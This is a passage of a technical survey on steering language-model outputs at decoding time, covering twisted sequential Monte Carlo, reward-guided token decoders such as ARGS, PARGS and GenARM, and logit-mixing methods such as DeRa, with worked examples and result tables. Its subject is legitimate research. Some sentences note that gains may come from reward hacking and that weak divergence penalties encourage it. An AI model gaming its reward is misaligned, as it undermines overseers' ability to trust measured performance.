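A person, rather than a network, can also supply the provisional score. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the example of favouring unfinished sentences that already contain words typical of the construction a learner should practise. This reduces the variance of the weights without changing the target. The provisional score ψ can also be 1 until the response ends. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) classifies Power-SMC this way. Power-SMC targets the base model's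 distribution raised to a power, and it reaches that target only as the number of particles goes to infinity.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues train the twist on two sets of prefixes, one drawn from the target and the other from the intermediate target that the current twist defines. Training raises the twist's logarithm on the first set and lowers it on the second, and the two adjustments cancel when the distributions match. This reduces the sum, over all lengths, of KL(g‖π), where g is the target's distribution over prefixes and π is the twist's intermediate target. This direction of the divergence is large if the twist gives almost no weight to prefixes that are common under the target. Zhao and colleagues chose it because an early mistake could otherwise make the sampler discard prefixes that lead to good responses.

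The method needs samples from the target, which the twist is supposed to help produce. If the base model satisfies a constraint often enough, rejection sampling can supply exact samples. Otherwise the sampler generates complete responses with its current twist, weights them by the true potential, and trains on the weighted set. Every prefix of a complete response also serves as a training example. This bootstrapping fails if no response in the batch has a positive potential, because the weights are then all zero and provide no training signal.

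The network's size affects how much computation each generated token needs. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a single new linear layer on top of the base model added almost no computation but was too limited. Three small layers added only a little more and usually worked well. A separate transformer roughly doubled the computation per token, and they judged it unnecessary for most of their tasks. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), which builds on their method, describes the same trade-off between a small add-on with limited capacity and a separate network that needs a second forward pass.

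### Measuring the distance to the target

The estimate of Z can also show how close a sampler is to its target, even when Z is unknown. The estimate is unbiased, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the mean of the estimate's logarithm over many runs is at most ln Z.

Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound on ln Z. They put one exact sample from the target among the particles, keep it through every resampling step, and let the other particles run as usual. The upper bound is the mean logarithm of the estimate over such runs. The gap between the two bounds is at least KL(q‖g) + KL(g‖q), where q is the distribution of the returned response, so a small gap proves that the sampler is close to the target in both directions.

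In the A/B example with masking as the proposal, ln Z is −1.71 and the bounds are as follows.

| Responses per batch | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Actual sum of divergences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.08 | −1.20 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −1.99 | −1.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 10 | −1.80 | −1.63 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

With one response, the gap equals the true sum of the 0.37 and 0.51 nats calculated earlier. With ten, it overstates the distance about threefold. The upper bound protects against the failure that the effective sample size cannot detect. Half of the exact samples begin with B, so B appears in at least half of the runs used to compute the upper bound, even if the proposal rarely generates it. However, the test needs exact samples from the target, so it works only when rejection sampling or some special trick can supply them.

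### The sentiment and infilling experiments

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds to compare six ways of training a sampler. Four of them, including contrastive learning, train a twist. Soft Q-learning trains it to satisfy the recursion for future values, SIXO trains it to distinguish target prefixes from base-model prefixes, and FUDGE trains it to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired property. The other two methods train the proposal directly. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(g‖q), and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises KL(q‖g).

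In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium continued the prompt "I bought this" with ten tokens. The potential was the probability, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, that the text was a one-star review. In the infilling task, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories wrote fifteen tokens to fit between a fixed opening and a given ten-token continuation. The potential was the probability that the model would write that continuation next.

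Exact samples for infilling cost almost nothing. The researchers let the model write 25 tokens and treated the last ten as the given continuation, which makes the first fifteen an exact sample from the target. They averaged over 2,000 such continuations. For the sentiment task they collected 2,000 exact samples by rejection sampling. The results, in nats, are:

| Method | Sentiment, KL(q‖g) | Sentiment, KL(g‖q) | Infilling, KL(q‖g) | Infilling, KL(g‖q) |
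|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| SIXO | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| FUDGE | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

Contrastive learning came closest to the target on sentiment. The methods that learn from target samples used approximate samples for that task, although rejection sampling could have supplied exact ones. DPG was clearly best on infilling, where it trained on exact samples. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing between the two methods according to whether the training samples are exact or approximate.

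These figures are for single responses drawn from each proposal, with no weighting or resampling. For the four twist methods, they therefore measure the error of a token-level rule with a learned future value. On sentiment, the best twist's error was about half a nat over ten tokens. On infilling, every method remained far from the target, probably because the future value there depends on ten specific later tokens. Both models were small even by 2024 standards, and the texts were much shorter than a typical chatbot answer, so the results are weak evidence of the size of the error in current systems.

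Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to rare undesirable outputs. Resampling was essential when the base model was the proposal, but it made no difference once the proposal included the twist.

### Twisted SMC since 2024

Later work has concentrated on twists that are hard to learn or inaccurate. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, found that contrastive learning works poorly when the base model rarely produces text that is likely under the target. They fine-tune the base model on the sampler's output, learn a new twist for the refined model, and repeat. To keep the target fixed, they multiply the potential by the ratio of the original model's probability to the refined model's. Successive rounds brought the proposal closer to the target, with most of the improvement in the first. Because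 the method changes the model's weights, it loses one advantage of steering.

When reward models are too confident about unfinished answers, resampling discards most alternatives early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) adjusts resampling to preserve diversity and adds a look-ahead to later steps.

Other researchers have applied the method to diffusion language models, which start from fully masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Examples include *Twist, Don't Tilt* and *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026). The latter learns the twist in advance to avoid estimating it by compute-heavy simulation during generation.

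Golowich and colleagues tested how the twist's accuracy affects sampling error. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with the same short-story prompt as both the base model and the target, so the true future value was 1 for every prefix. They varied only the twist's accuracy, by distorting this value in 50 ways, each of which favoured a different style of story early in the response and faded out by the end. They ran SMC with 32 particles on responses of 64 tokens and measured the error by comparing the average log-probabilities of the sampler's output with those of true target samples. The error was larger when the distorted value was further from the true one. In a separate comparison with 2 to 128 particles, SMC had a consistently lower error than importance sampling or best-of-n.

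SMC with a perfect twist is still inexact if the proposal is the base model. Golowich and colleagues prove that the number of particles must then grow with the length of the response, whereas a decoder that includes the true future value in the proposal needs only one. The better proposal takes more computation per step because the decoder must score every candidate token, not just the one it draws. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) analyses this trade-off and finds that one particle can be enough when the estimated values nearly satisfy the Bellman equation.

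## Reward-guided decoding and the estimate of future reward

Twisted SMC estimates the future value and then uses weights to correct the estimate's errors. Many reward-guided decoders leave out the weights. They write a single response, so any error in the estimate goes straight into it. They choose the next token with probability

q(s | x) = p(s | x) · exp(v(xs)/β) / Lₜ

where v(xs) is a score for the prefix x extended by the token s. The rule is exact if v equals the soft value U(xs) = β · ln V(xs), or differs from it by an amount that is the same for every candidate token. Researchers have used quite different quantities for v, and some of them would give the wrong distribution even after perfect training.

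### Classifying unfinished text

For a yes-or-no attribute, such as a formal tone, the future value V(x) is the probability that the base model's completion of x will have the attribute. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier b(x) to predict this probability. It labels finished texts and gives every prefix of a text the same label as the whole. With the usual log loss, the loss for a prefix x is −ln b(x) if its text has the attribute and −ln(1 − b(x)) if not. The average loss is lowest when b(x) equals the share of training texts beginning with x that have the attribute. If the base model generated those texts, that share is V(x). The decoder multiplies the probability of each next token s by b(xs) and rescales.

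With a perfect classifier, this rule would be exact except that the decoder scores only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. Any response that needs a token outside those 200 gets probability zero, and no later weighting could change that.

Yang and Klein tested the method on poetry. GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that kept the metre, rhymed, and ended a sentence. In one case, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". The model could have written "clear" after seven syllables, which would have been too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. Classifying only the text so far would have given no reason to prefer "pretty".

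The steered model met all three requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check 45% of the time. An exact sampler would never fail, so the steered model's 56% failure rate gives an idea of how far the estimate was from the true future value. Part of the error may come from multiplying the results of separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, which the researchers trained on 10 million GPT-2 texts. Multiplying them is correct only if the three properties are independent given the prefix.

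### Averaging the reward

When the reward is a number, a natural choice is to train a network to predict it from the prefix. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, do this with a squared error. For a text of l tokens with known score r, the loss is

Σ t · (v(xₜ) − r)² / (l(l+1)/2)

where xₜ is the prefix of length t, so later prefixes count more. The decoder then applies the rule above to the k most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues compare this to soft best-of-n, with single tokens as the candidates instead of whole responses.

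Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, call their network a prefix scorer and give two ways to train it. The first minimises ½ · Σ (v(xₜ) − r(y))² over the prefixes of responses generated by the base model. The second, CD-Q, replaces r(y) at each unfinished prefix with Σ p(s | xₜ) · v(xₜs), the average of the network's current scores one token later. CD-Q uses the true reward only at the end of the response, and it can learn from responses that the base model did not generate.

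Predicting the mean minimizes squared error, so all these losses train a model to predict an average reward. Controlled decoding averages over the base model's completions, while reward-augmented decoding averages over the training texts, which in the toxicity experiment were two million human-written comments. The exact rule instead requires the soft value β · ln E[exp(r/β)], where the expectation is over the base model's completions.

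The soft value is never below the average reward. When rewards vary little compared with β, the gap is roughly their variance divided by 2β. The gap would do no harm if it were the same for every candidate token, but rewards vary much more after some prefixes than after others. Suppose β = 1 and the base model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens. One leads to a steady prefix, whose completions all score −0.5. The other leads to a risky prefix, whose completions score −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

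| | Steady prefix | Risky prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.5 | −1 |
| Soft value, ln E[exp(r)] | −0.5 | −0.105 |
| Probability of choosing it, using the average | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Probability of choosing it, exact rule | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The two rules rank the prefixes in opposite order. If both steer the rest of the response exactly, the rule based on the average has a divergence KL(q‖g) of about 0.10 nats, all from this one token.

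As with the uncertain prefix in the earlier example, the exact rule can tolerate the risk only because it keeps steering the tokens that follow. After the risky prefix, it lowers the probability of a reward of −10 from 0.1 to 0.1 × e⁻¹⁰ / 0.9, or about one in 200,000. If a decoder steered only this one token and then left the base model to finish, the average reward would be the right quantity to use.

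Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule maximises the gain in average reward minus a penalty for how far the next token's distribution diverges from the base model's, assuming that the base model writes everything after that token. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses. Their decoder applies the rule at every token, so it optimises each step as if it would not steer any later ones.

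The average has practical advantages over the soft value. It does not depend on β, so one network works for every steering strength. At small β, the soft value can also depend on a few high-reward completions that a training sample may miss.

Whether the average is the more cautious choice depends on what the reward measures. In the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments of Mudgal and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the response is good, so −10 means a probability of about 0.00005 and −0.5 means 0.61. If the classifier is right, the risky prefix leads to a good response 90% of the time even without further steering, and the steady prefix only 61% of the time. Averaging the logarithms therefore picks the worse prefix. If −10 instead measures the size of a harm, the average is safer to use when the decoder's later steering may fail.

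The prefix scorers in these experiments were also less accurate on finished responses than the reward model that had supplied their training scores. On held-out pairs, they picked the response that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. A finished response has no tokens left to generate, so its average reward and soft value are the same, and the lost accuracy must come from training. Token-by-token steering improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little.

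The same scorers worked much better on blocks of tokens. The decoder draws K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. Larger blocks, up to the 32 tokens tested, gave a better trade-off between quality and divergence from the base model. In a simpler test that rewarded response length, blockwise decoding with K = 6 came close to best-of-50. Blockwise decoding did not match best-of-n for helpfulness and harmlessness.

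### Reward models built for whole responses

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, skip the training of a prefix scorer. They take an ordinary reward model and apply it to unfinished text. Its training data are pairs of finished responses, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and it minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the standard loss for paired comparisons:

−ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

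For each of the k most likely tokens, the decoder adds w · r(xs) to the base model's score, where w replaces 1/β. It then either samples a token using the adjusted scores or takes the one with the highest score. Always taking the highest gives one fixed response per prompt, so that version searches for a good response rather than trying to sample from the reward-tilted target.

With LLaMA-7B as the base model, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 judged its responses at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons. The same reward model guided the decoder and measured the reward, so part of the gain could be reward hacking. As the weight w increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole response.

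Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that training a reward model only on finished responses does not determine how it scores prefixes. Two reward models can give every finished response the same score, and so have the same loss, while scoring unfinished responses completely differently. In the extreme case, a model scores every prefix zero and gives the whole reward at the last token. A decoder that uses this model samples from the unsteered base model until the last token, when it is usually too late to change much.

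Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes as well. For every length i, it adds the loss

−ln σ(r(y⁺₁…y⁺ᵢ) − r(y⁻₁…y⁻ᵢ))

so the opening of a preferred response counts as preferred. Rashid and colleagues concede that people could hardly judge such fragments directly. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a response continuing the first prefix would win against a response continuing the second.

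These log-odds still differ from the soft value. Suppose people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards in the table above. A completion of the risky prefix then beats a completion of the steady one with probability 0.9 × σ(0.5) + 0.1 × σ(−9.5) ≈ 0.56, and PARGS would score the risky prefix 0.24 higher. The exact difference in soft value is 0.39, and the difference in average reward is −0.5. PARGS ranks the two prefixes correctly here but understates the gap. It also averages over the responses in the preference data, which the base model may not have written.

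Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder does not sample from a single target. The prefix scores define a separate reward-tilted distribution for each length, and the next-token rule is proportional to the ratio of the distributions for two neighbouring lengths. They call this a necessary trade-off because the exact rule would take too much computation. The trade-off is necessary for a decoder that writes one response and cannot correct it, but with importance weights, the same prefix scores could serve as a twist for a single target.

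The theorem about prefix scores describes what training permits, and a trained network may behave better. On the summarisation of Reddit posts, Rashid and colleagues used a separate reward model for scoring and measured an average reward of −0.11 without steering, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with PARGS, with standard errors between 0.2 and 0.3. Given how much ARGS gained, the whole-response model's scores for prefixes must have carried a good deal of information. But in translation from English to German, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, while the greedy version of PARGS raised it to 33.2. The uncertainty on each figure is about 3.5 points, so the translation result is weak evidence by itself.

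Later researchers have mostly accepted the objection and changed the reward model. ARGS is still used as a baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), but its results depend heavily on the weight w. Khanov and colleagues used w = 1.5 with LLaMA-7B. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that this weight produced gibberish in longer answers from a different model family, and reduced it to 0.4. The 2026 paper uses 0.5 on four of its benchmarks and 1.0 on the fifth.

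### Rewards that split into token terms

Xu and colleagues make the same objection to ARGS and answer it by building the reward from token scores. Their reward model is itself a language model, here called ρ, and the reward of a response is its log-probability under ρ:

r(y) = ln ρ(y) = ln ρ(y₁) + ln ρ(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln ρ(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on whole responses, with the rewards multiplied by a constant. The decoder then draws the next token from

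q(s | x) = p(s | x) · ρ(s | x)^(1/β) / Lₜ

One run of ρ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the decoder does not have to test candidates separately.

Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting this constant does not change the reward-tilted target. They conclude that their reward model, though restricted to log-probabilities, can guide the base model towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model could. However, the theorem is about the target for whole responses, and its proof does not cover the rescaling that the decoder does at every token.

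The difference appears in the A/B example, where the base model usually starts with A and then rarely gives a safe response. If a safe response has reward 1 and an unsafe one 0, a perfectly trained ρ gives each of the two safe responses a probability of 0.366 and each of the two unsafe ones 0.134. A and B each begin one safe and one unsafe response, so ρ gives each a probability of 0.5, and the decoder still starts with A 90% of the time. A rule that ignores the reward until the last token makes the same error.

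In general, a perfectly trained ρ(s | x) compares candidate prefixes by the sum of exp(r(y)) over their completions, counting every completion equally. The future value instead weights each completion by its probability under the base model. GenARM's reward model is trained without the base model, so the same ρ can steer many different base models, but ρ does not reflect that this base model rarely writes a high-reward completion after A.

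Xu and colleagues give a reason to think that the token scores account for future reward. Under a particular theory of how people form preferences, ln ρ(s | x) measures how much choosing s changes the best attainable future return. That return assumes a policy that maximises reward and randomness together, so the result does not answer the objection about the base model. In practice, ρ starts from a language model and trains only on fluent responses. Its scores may therefore partly reflect what a base model would plausibly write, but the theory does not determine how much.

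Several methods keep this form of reward. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) adapt it to users who weigh several objectives differently. *PARM* combines the preferences inside one reward model, while GenARM runs a separate model for each objective and multiplies their probabilities. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies probabilities in the same way to stop models from describing things that are not in a picture. Its preference pairs require no human labels. The preferred answer merges the model's answers for several altered versions of the image, and the rejected answer is the one the model gives for the original.

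Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, presented a close relative, the Residual Alignment Model, in 2025. Its target is p(y) · ρ(y) / Z, and the loss for the small model ρ is

−E₊[ln ρ(y)] + α · E₋[ln ρ(y)]

where the first average is over good responses and the second is over responses from the base model, or over rejected responses if the data are preference pairs. The exact maximum-likelihood loss would contain ln E₋[ρ(y)], with the average over the base model's responses, in place of the second average. The derivation replaces this logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, the same substitution that separates the average reward from the soft value. In tests on preference data, values of α between 0.00001 and 0.1 gave similar results. With α that small, the training is close to ordinary fine-tuning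 on good responses. The model ρ then learns what good responses look like, when the target calls for the ratio of their probability to the base model's.

The decoder draws several candidate tokens from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to ρ(s | x). Liu, Liu and colleagues state that this token-level rule reproduces the whole-response target exactly, but their proof wrongly replaces a sum over whole responses with a product of per-token sums. This step is not valid in general because each token's sum depends on the prefix. In the A/B example with the perfectly trained ρ, the sum at the second token is 0.32 after A and 0.68 after B, so the target gives A a probability of 0.81, while the rule gives it 0.9.

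The implementation makes another departure when ρ has fewer than 7 billion parameters. The decoder then ignores ρ at any step where ρ's next-token distribution is more than 0.1 nats from the base model's. This is meant to protect the text from a weak aligner, but it also limits the small model's influence to steps where its predictions are already close to the base model's.

### Rollouts and log-ratios

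A decoder can also estimate the future value by generating several completions (rollouts) with the base model for each candidate token, scoring the finished texts, and averaging exp(r/β). This average is an unbiased estimate of V(xs), and it uses the reward model only on the kind of text it was trained on. However, with ten candidates and 100 tokens still to write, even one rollout per candidate means generating about 1,000 tokens to choose one. An estimate from a single rollout is also noisy, and for the risky prefix in the table it would miss the danger nine times in ten.

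Implementations therefore cut rollouts short. Xu and colleagues tested Transfer-Q, a 2024 method meant to score ten candidates by completing each one. Its code adds only 20 tokens to each candidate, so the reward model still scores unfinished text, and the objection to ARGS also applies to Transfer-Q.

A preference-tuned model can provide another estimate without new training. Let a be a small tuned model and p₀ the same model before tuning. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores a prefix by the log-ratio ln[a(x)/p₀(x)] and uses the score to steer a larger model. This can work because the target's probability of a prefix is p(x) · V(x) / Z, where V(x) is the exponential average that the exact rule requires. If the tuning reached its optimum, a(x)/p₀(x) equals V(x)/Z, so the log-ratio equals ln V(x) up to a constant and needs only probabilities that the small models already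 compute.

However, the score is the future value for the small model's completions. A large model might recover easily from a prefix that the small model would handle badly, or the reverse. Ding and colleagues use the score in a tree search, which extends promising prefixes by short chunks and passes the highest score found back up the tree. They then rank the finished responses with the small models and return the best. Taking the maximum instead of an average makes this a search for one high-scoring response, so a better search would not bring the output closer to the reward-tilted target.

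### Costs and measured results

The computation needed for an estimate depends mainly on how many times the decoder must run the reward model for each token, and on the relative sizes of the reward model and the base model. Reward-augmented decoding uses a reward model that reads only from left to right, so it can store its work on the prefix and process just the new token for each candidate. In the table, "times" compares total computation with that of unsteered generation, and the timings are for 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter base model and reward model on one graphics card.

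| Method | Extra work per token | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-augmented decoding | One reward-model run per candidate | 3.4 times with GPT-2 Large, 1.03 times with LLaMA 65B |
| PARGS | Ten reward-model runs | 5.3 times with GPT-2 Large, 1.47 times with Llama 2 7B |
| ARGS | Ten reward-model runs | 7.7 seconds |
| GenARM | One reward-model run | 7.3 seconds |
| Transfer-Q | Ten continuations of 20 tokens, then scoring | 131 seconds |

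ARGS is barely slower than GenARM, probably because the GPU scores the ten candidates in parallel. Controlled decoding also needs only one run of its prefix scorer per token, and FUDGE reduces computation by using a classifier much smaller than the base model.

Xu and colleagues compared several of these methods on 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured each method's win rate against a model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), counting a tie as half a win. ARGS scored 27%, Transfer-Q 34% and GenARM 51%. CARDS, which builds a response from short segments chosen with a whole-response reward model, scored 42% and took 87 seconds to generate 128 tokens. GenARM's token-level reward model did better than whole-response models applied to fragments. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of estimating future reward, because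 the methods also differ in steering strength and in whether they sample or take the highest score.

Best-of-n is a useful comparison because it scores only finished responses and needs no estimate of future reward. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, PARGS had a slightly higher average reward than best-of-10 on summaries (2.36 against 2.20), but a much lower one on dialogue (−0.88 against 0.17) and on a general set of instructions (0.21 against 1.15). Best-of-10 takes ten times as much computation as one unsteered response, but a good estimate of future reward should have closed more of that gap. GenARM did better, beating best-of-16 in direct comparisons when it used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement gained by training that model with DPO.

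For the Residual Alignment Model, Liu, Liu and colleagues report gains even on top of a model that had already had DPO training. A 1-billion-parameter aligner raised the harmlessness win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 73.1% to 79.9%, after a correction for length. They also trained a controlled-decoding scorer of the same size and compared the two on a base model without DPO training:

| | Base model | Controlled decoding | Residual Alignment Model |
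|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, length-corrected win rate | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Summaries, raw win rate | 49.0% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| Harmlessness, length-corrected win rate | 66.6% | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Harmlessness, raw win rate | 64.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |

Controlled decoding is ahead on the raw rates but behind after the correction for length, because it made responses longer, by 22% on the harmlessness prompts. Each figure comes from 300 examples, so the differences on harmlessness are too small to show which method is better.

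Other results from 2025 agree but compare fewer of the methods. Ding and colleagues report that tree search with the log-ratio raised Llama 3 8B's average reward on summaries from 1.89 to 2.19. Chen and colleagues report gains of 8.6% on MMVet, a general test of vision-language models, and 6.7% on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not there. Their reward model took 0.4 hours to train, while the methods that retrained the base model took at least 6.8 hours. All these experiments measure rewards, win rates or accuracy, but not the divergence from the reward-tilted target. A method can improve on these measures by steering more strongly toward high reward, so the results rank the decoders but don't show which one estimates future value best.

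## Combining, rescaling and sharpening models token by token

A decoder can steer without a reward model by combining the next-token probabilities of several language models, or by raising one model's probabilities to a power. The potential then consists entirely of model probabilities. The decoder can compute these exactly for any prefix, but it still lacks the future value. The error of the token-level rule is therefore easier to isolate than in reward-guided decoding, where it mixes with errors in the reward model.

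### Mixing a base model with an aligned one

The geometric mixture of a base model p and a version a aligned at strength β stands in for a model retrained at strength β/λ. Liu and colleagues approximate this mixture with decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which applies the whole-response formula to each token:

q(s | x) = p(s | x)^(1−λ) · a(s | x)^λ / Lₜ, with Lₜ = Σ p(s | x)^(1−λ) · a(s | x)^λ

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then exponentiates and rescales these scores to get probabilities. Multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding multiples of logits, so DeRa only has to add λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the base model's.

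At λ = 0 the step normaliser is the sum of the base model's probabilities, and at λ = 1 it is the sum of the aligned model's. Both sums are 1 at every step, so the rule is exact at these two settings. At any other λ,

ln Lₜ = (λ − 1) · D_λ(a‖p)

where D_λ is the Rényi divergence of order λ between the two next-token distributions. The formula is the definition of D_λ rearranged. Like the KL divergence, D_λ is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it approaches KL(a‖p) as λ approaches 1.

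The step normaliser therefore measures how much the two models disagree about the next token. By the weight identity, a λ between 0 and 1 makes the rule produce too many responses along which the models disagree unusually much. A λ above 1 makes it produce too few of them. The future value has a matching form:

V(x) = [a(x)/p(x)]^λ · exp((λ − 1) · D)

where D is the Rényi divergence between the two models' distributions over completions of x. DeRa keeps the first factor and sets the second to 1, so it ignores any disagreement still to come.

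The A/B example shows roughly how large the error is. The base model starts with A 90% of the time, and the second token is safe with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Let the aligned model be the exact reward-tilted target for β = 0.5, with reward 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one.

| λ | Starts with A, target | Starts with A, DeRa | Unsafe, target | Unsafe, DeRa | KL(q‖g), nats |
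|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 82% | 63% | 63% | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| 2 | 54% | 35% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 0.65 |

DeRa's error is negligible when it interpolates between the two models, but grows quickly when it extrapolates beyond the aligned model. At λ = 2, the rule scores each first token by the square of the average of exp(r/β) over its completions, while the target requires the average of the square. After B, the square of the average is 45.6 and the average of the square is 49.2. After A, they are 2.7 and 6.4, which are proportionally further apart because the rewards vary more. DeRa therefore penalises A too heavily.

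Liu and colleagues tested whether DeRa predicts the result of retraining. In a toy task, a small T5 model summarised news articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries whose length was between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. Realigned and retrained models had similar rewards and length distributions at each λ. In a harder test, a larger T5 model aligned at β = 0.1 summarised Reddit posts. They varied λ from 0.5 to 10, retrained a model at each corresponding strength, and had PaLM 2 judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of realigned and retrained models stayed close, even for λ above 1. Both kinds of model did better with a weaker penalty than β = 0.1, so they had found a better strength with DeRa, without retraining.

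DeRa is mainly useful for finding a good strength, and the experiment supports that use. But similar win rates do not show that the distributions are similar. In the last row of the table, a judge who looked only at safety would rate DeRa and the target equally, although one starts 0.8% of its responses with A and the other 50%. The length test compares whole distributions, but only of one property. The retrained models also only approximate the target, so DeRa and the retrained models could agree with each other and both differ from the target.

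The generated text deteriorated at high λ. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the chat model Zephyr-7B gave instructions at λ = 0 and a warning at λ = 1, but the warning was losing coherence by λ = 10. When PaLM 2 rewrote lists of arguments as prose, it invented less content at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. These failures may come from the token-level rule, the target, or both, since a weak penalty on divergence encourages reward hacking even with exact sampling.

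### Borrowing the change from a smaller model

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning, two methods that Liu and colleagues compare with DeRa, transfer the effect of training from a small model to a large one. Let P be the large model, a the small tuned model and p₀ the small model before tuning. The whole-response target is

g(y) = P(y) · [a(y)/p₀(y)]^λ / Z

and the decoder approximates it by adding λ times the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. DeRa is the special case in which P and p₀ are the same model. If the small model's tuning reached its optimum, the target at λ = 1 is the large model aligned to the same reward at the same strength.

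But the token-level rule is no longer exact at λ = 1. Its step normaliser is the average of a(s | x)/p₀(s | x) under the large model, which generally differs from 1 when the large model differs from p₀. Suppose the two small models are those of the table above at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and the large model differs from the small base model only in giving a safe response half the time after A. The target then starts with A 85% of the time, but the rule does so only 69% of the time, because it applies the small tuned model's shift away from A even though the large model is more likely to give a safe response after A.

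Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning is competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on various benchmarks, but benchmark scores do not measure the distance to the sequence-level target.

### Products of prompts and models

Chan and colleagues compared whole-response and token-level products. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping that the product of the two distributions would favour people who are both physicists and authors. A beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial texts at each step, found 200 completions using the token-level product. They then scored each completion in two ways. The token-level score multiplies the two next-token probabilities and rescales at every step. The whole-string score multiplies the probabilities of the finished strings and rescales once, over the 200 completions.

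A further check compared both sets of scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gave the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-string scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Words such as "a" and "my" are likely openings after both prompts, so the token-level product favors them without accounting for whether the prompts agree on the rest of the completion.

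The usual difference is probably smaller than the gap between 0.958 and 0.090. The beam search selected strings with high token-level scores, which narrows the range of those scores and tends to lower their correlation with anything else. The test also used only one pair of prompts and an old, small model.

Chan and colleagues tested the practical effect on five tasks by combining two prompts in each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 (14B). They ran SMC with ten particles on 100 examples per task and measured the share of the particles' total weight that fell on correct answers. Each cell below gives this percentage for the better single prompt, the product and the average, in that order.

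| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 / 41.2 / 37.5 | 13.6 / 15.8 / 9.6 | 26.2 / 28.5 / 27.3 |
| Database queries | 36.9 / 41.9 / 39.3 | 54.5 / 56.2 / 52.4 | 36.4 / 35.7 / 33.6 |
| JSON documents | 86.1 / 88.9 / 86.9 | 95.9 / 95.5 / 95.5 | 87.8 / 87.1 / 86.1 |
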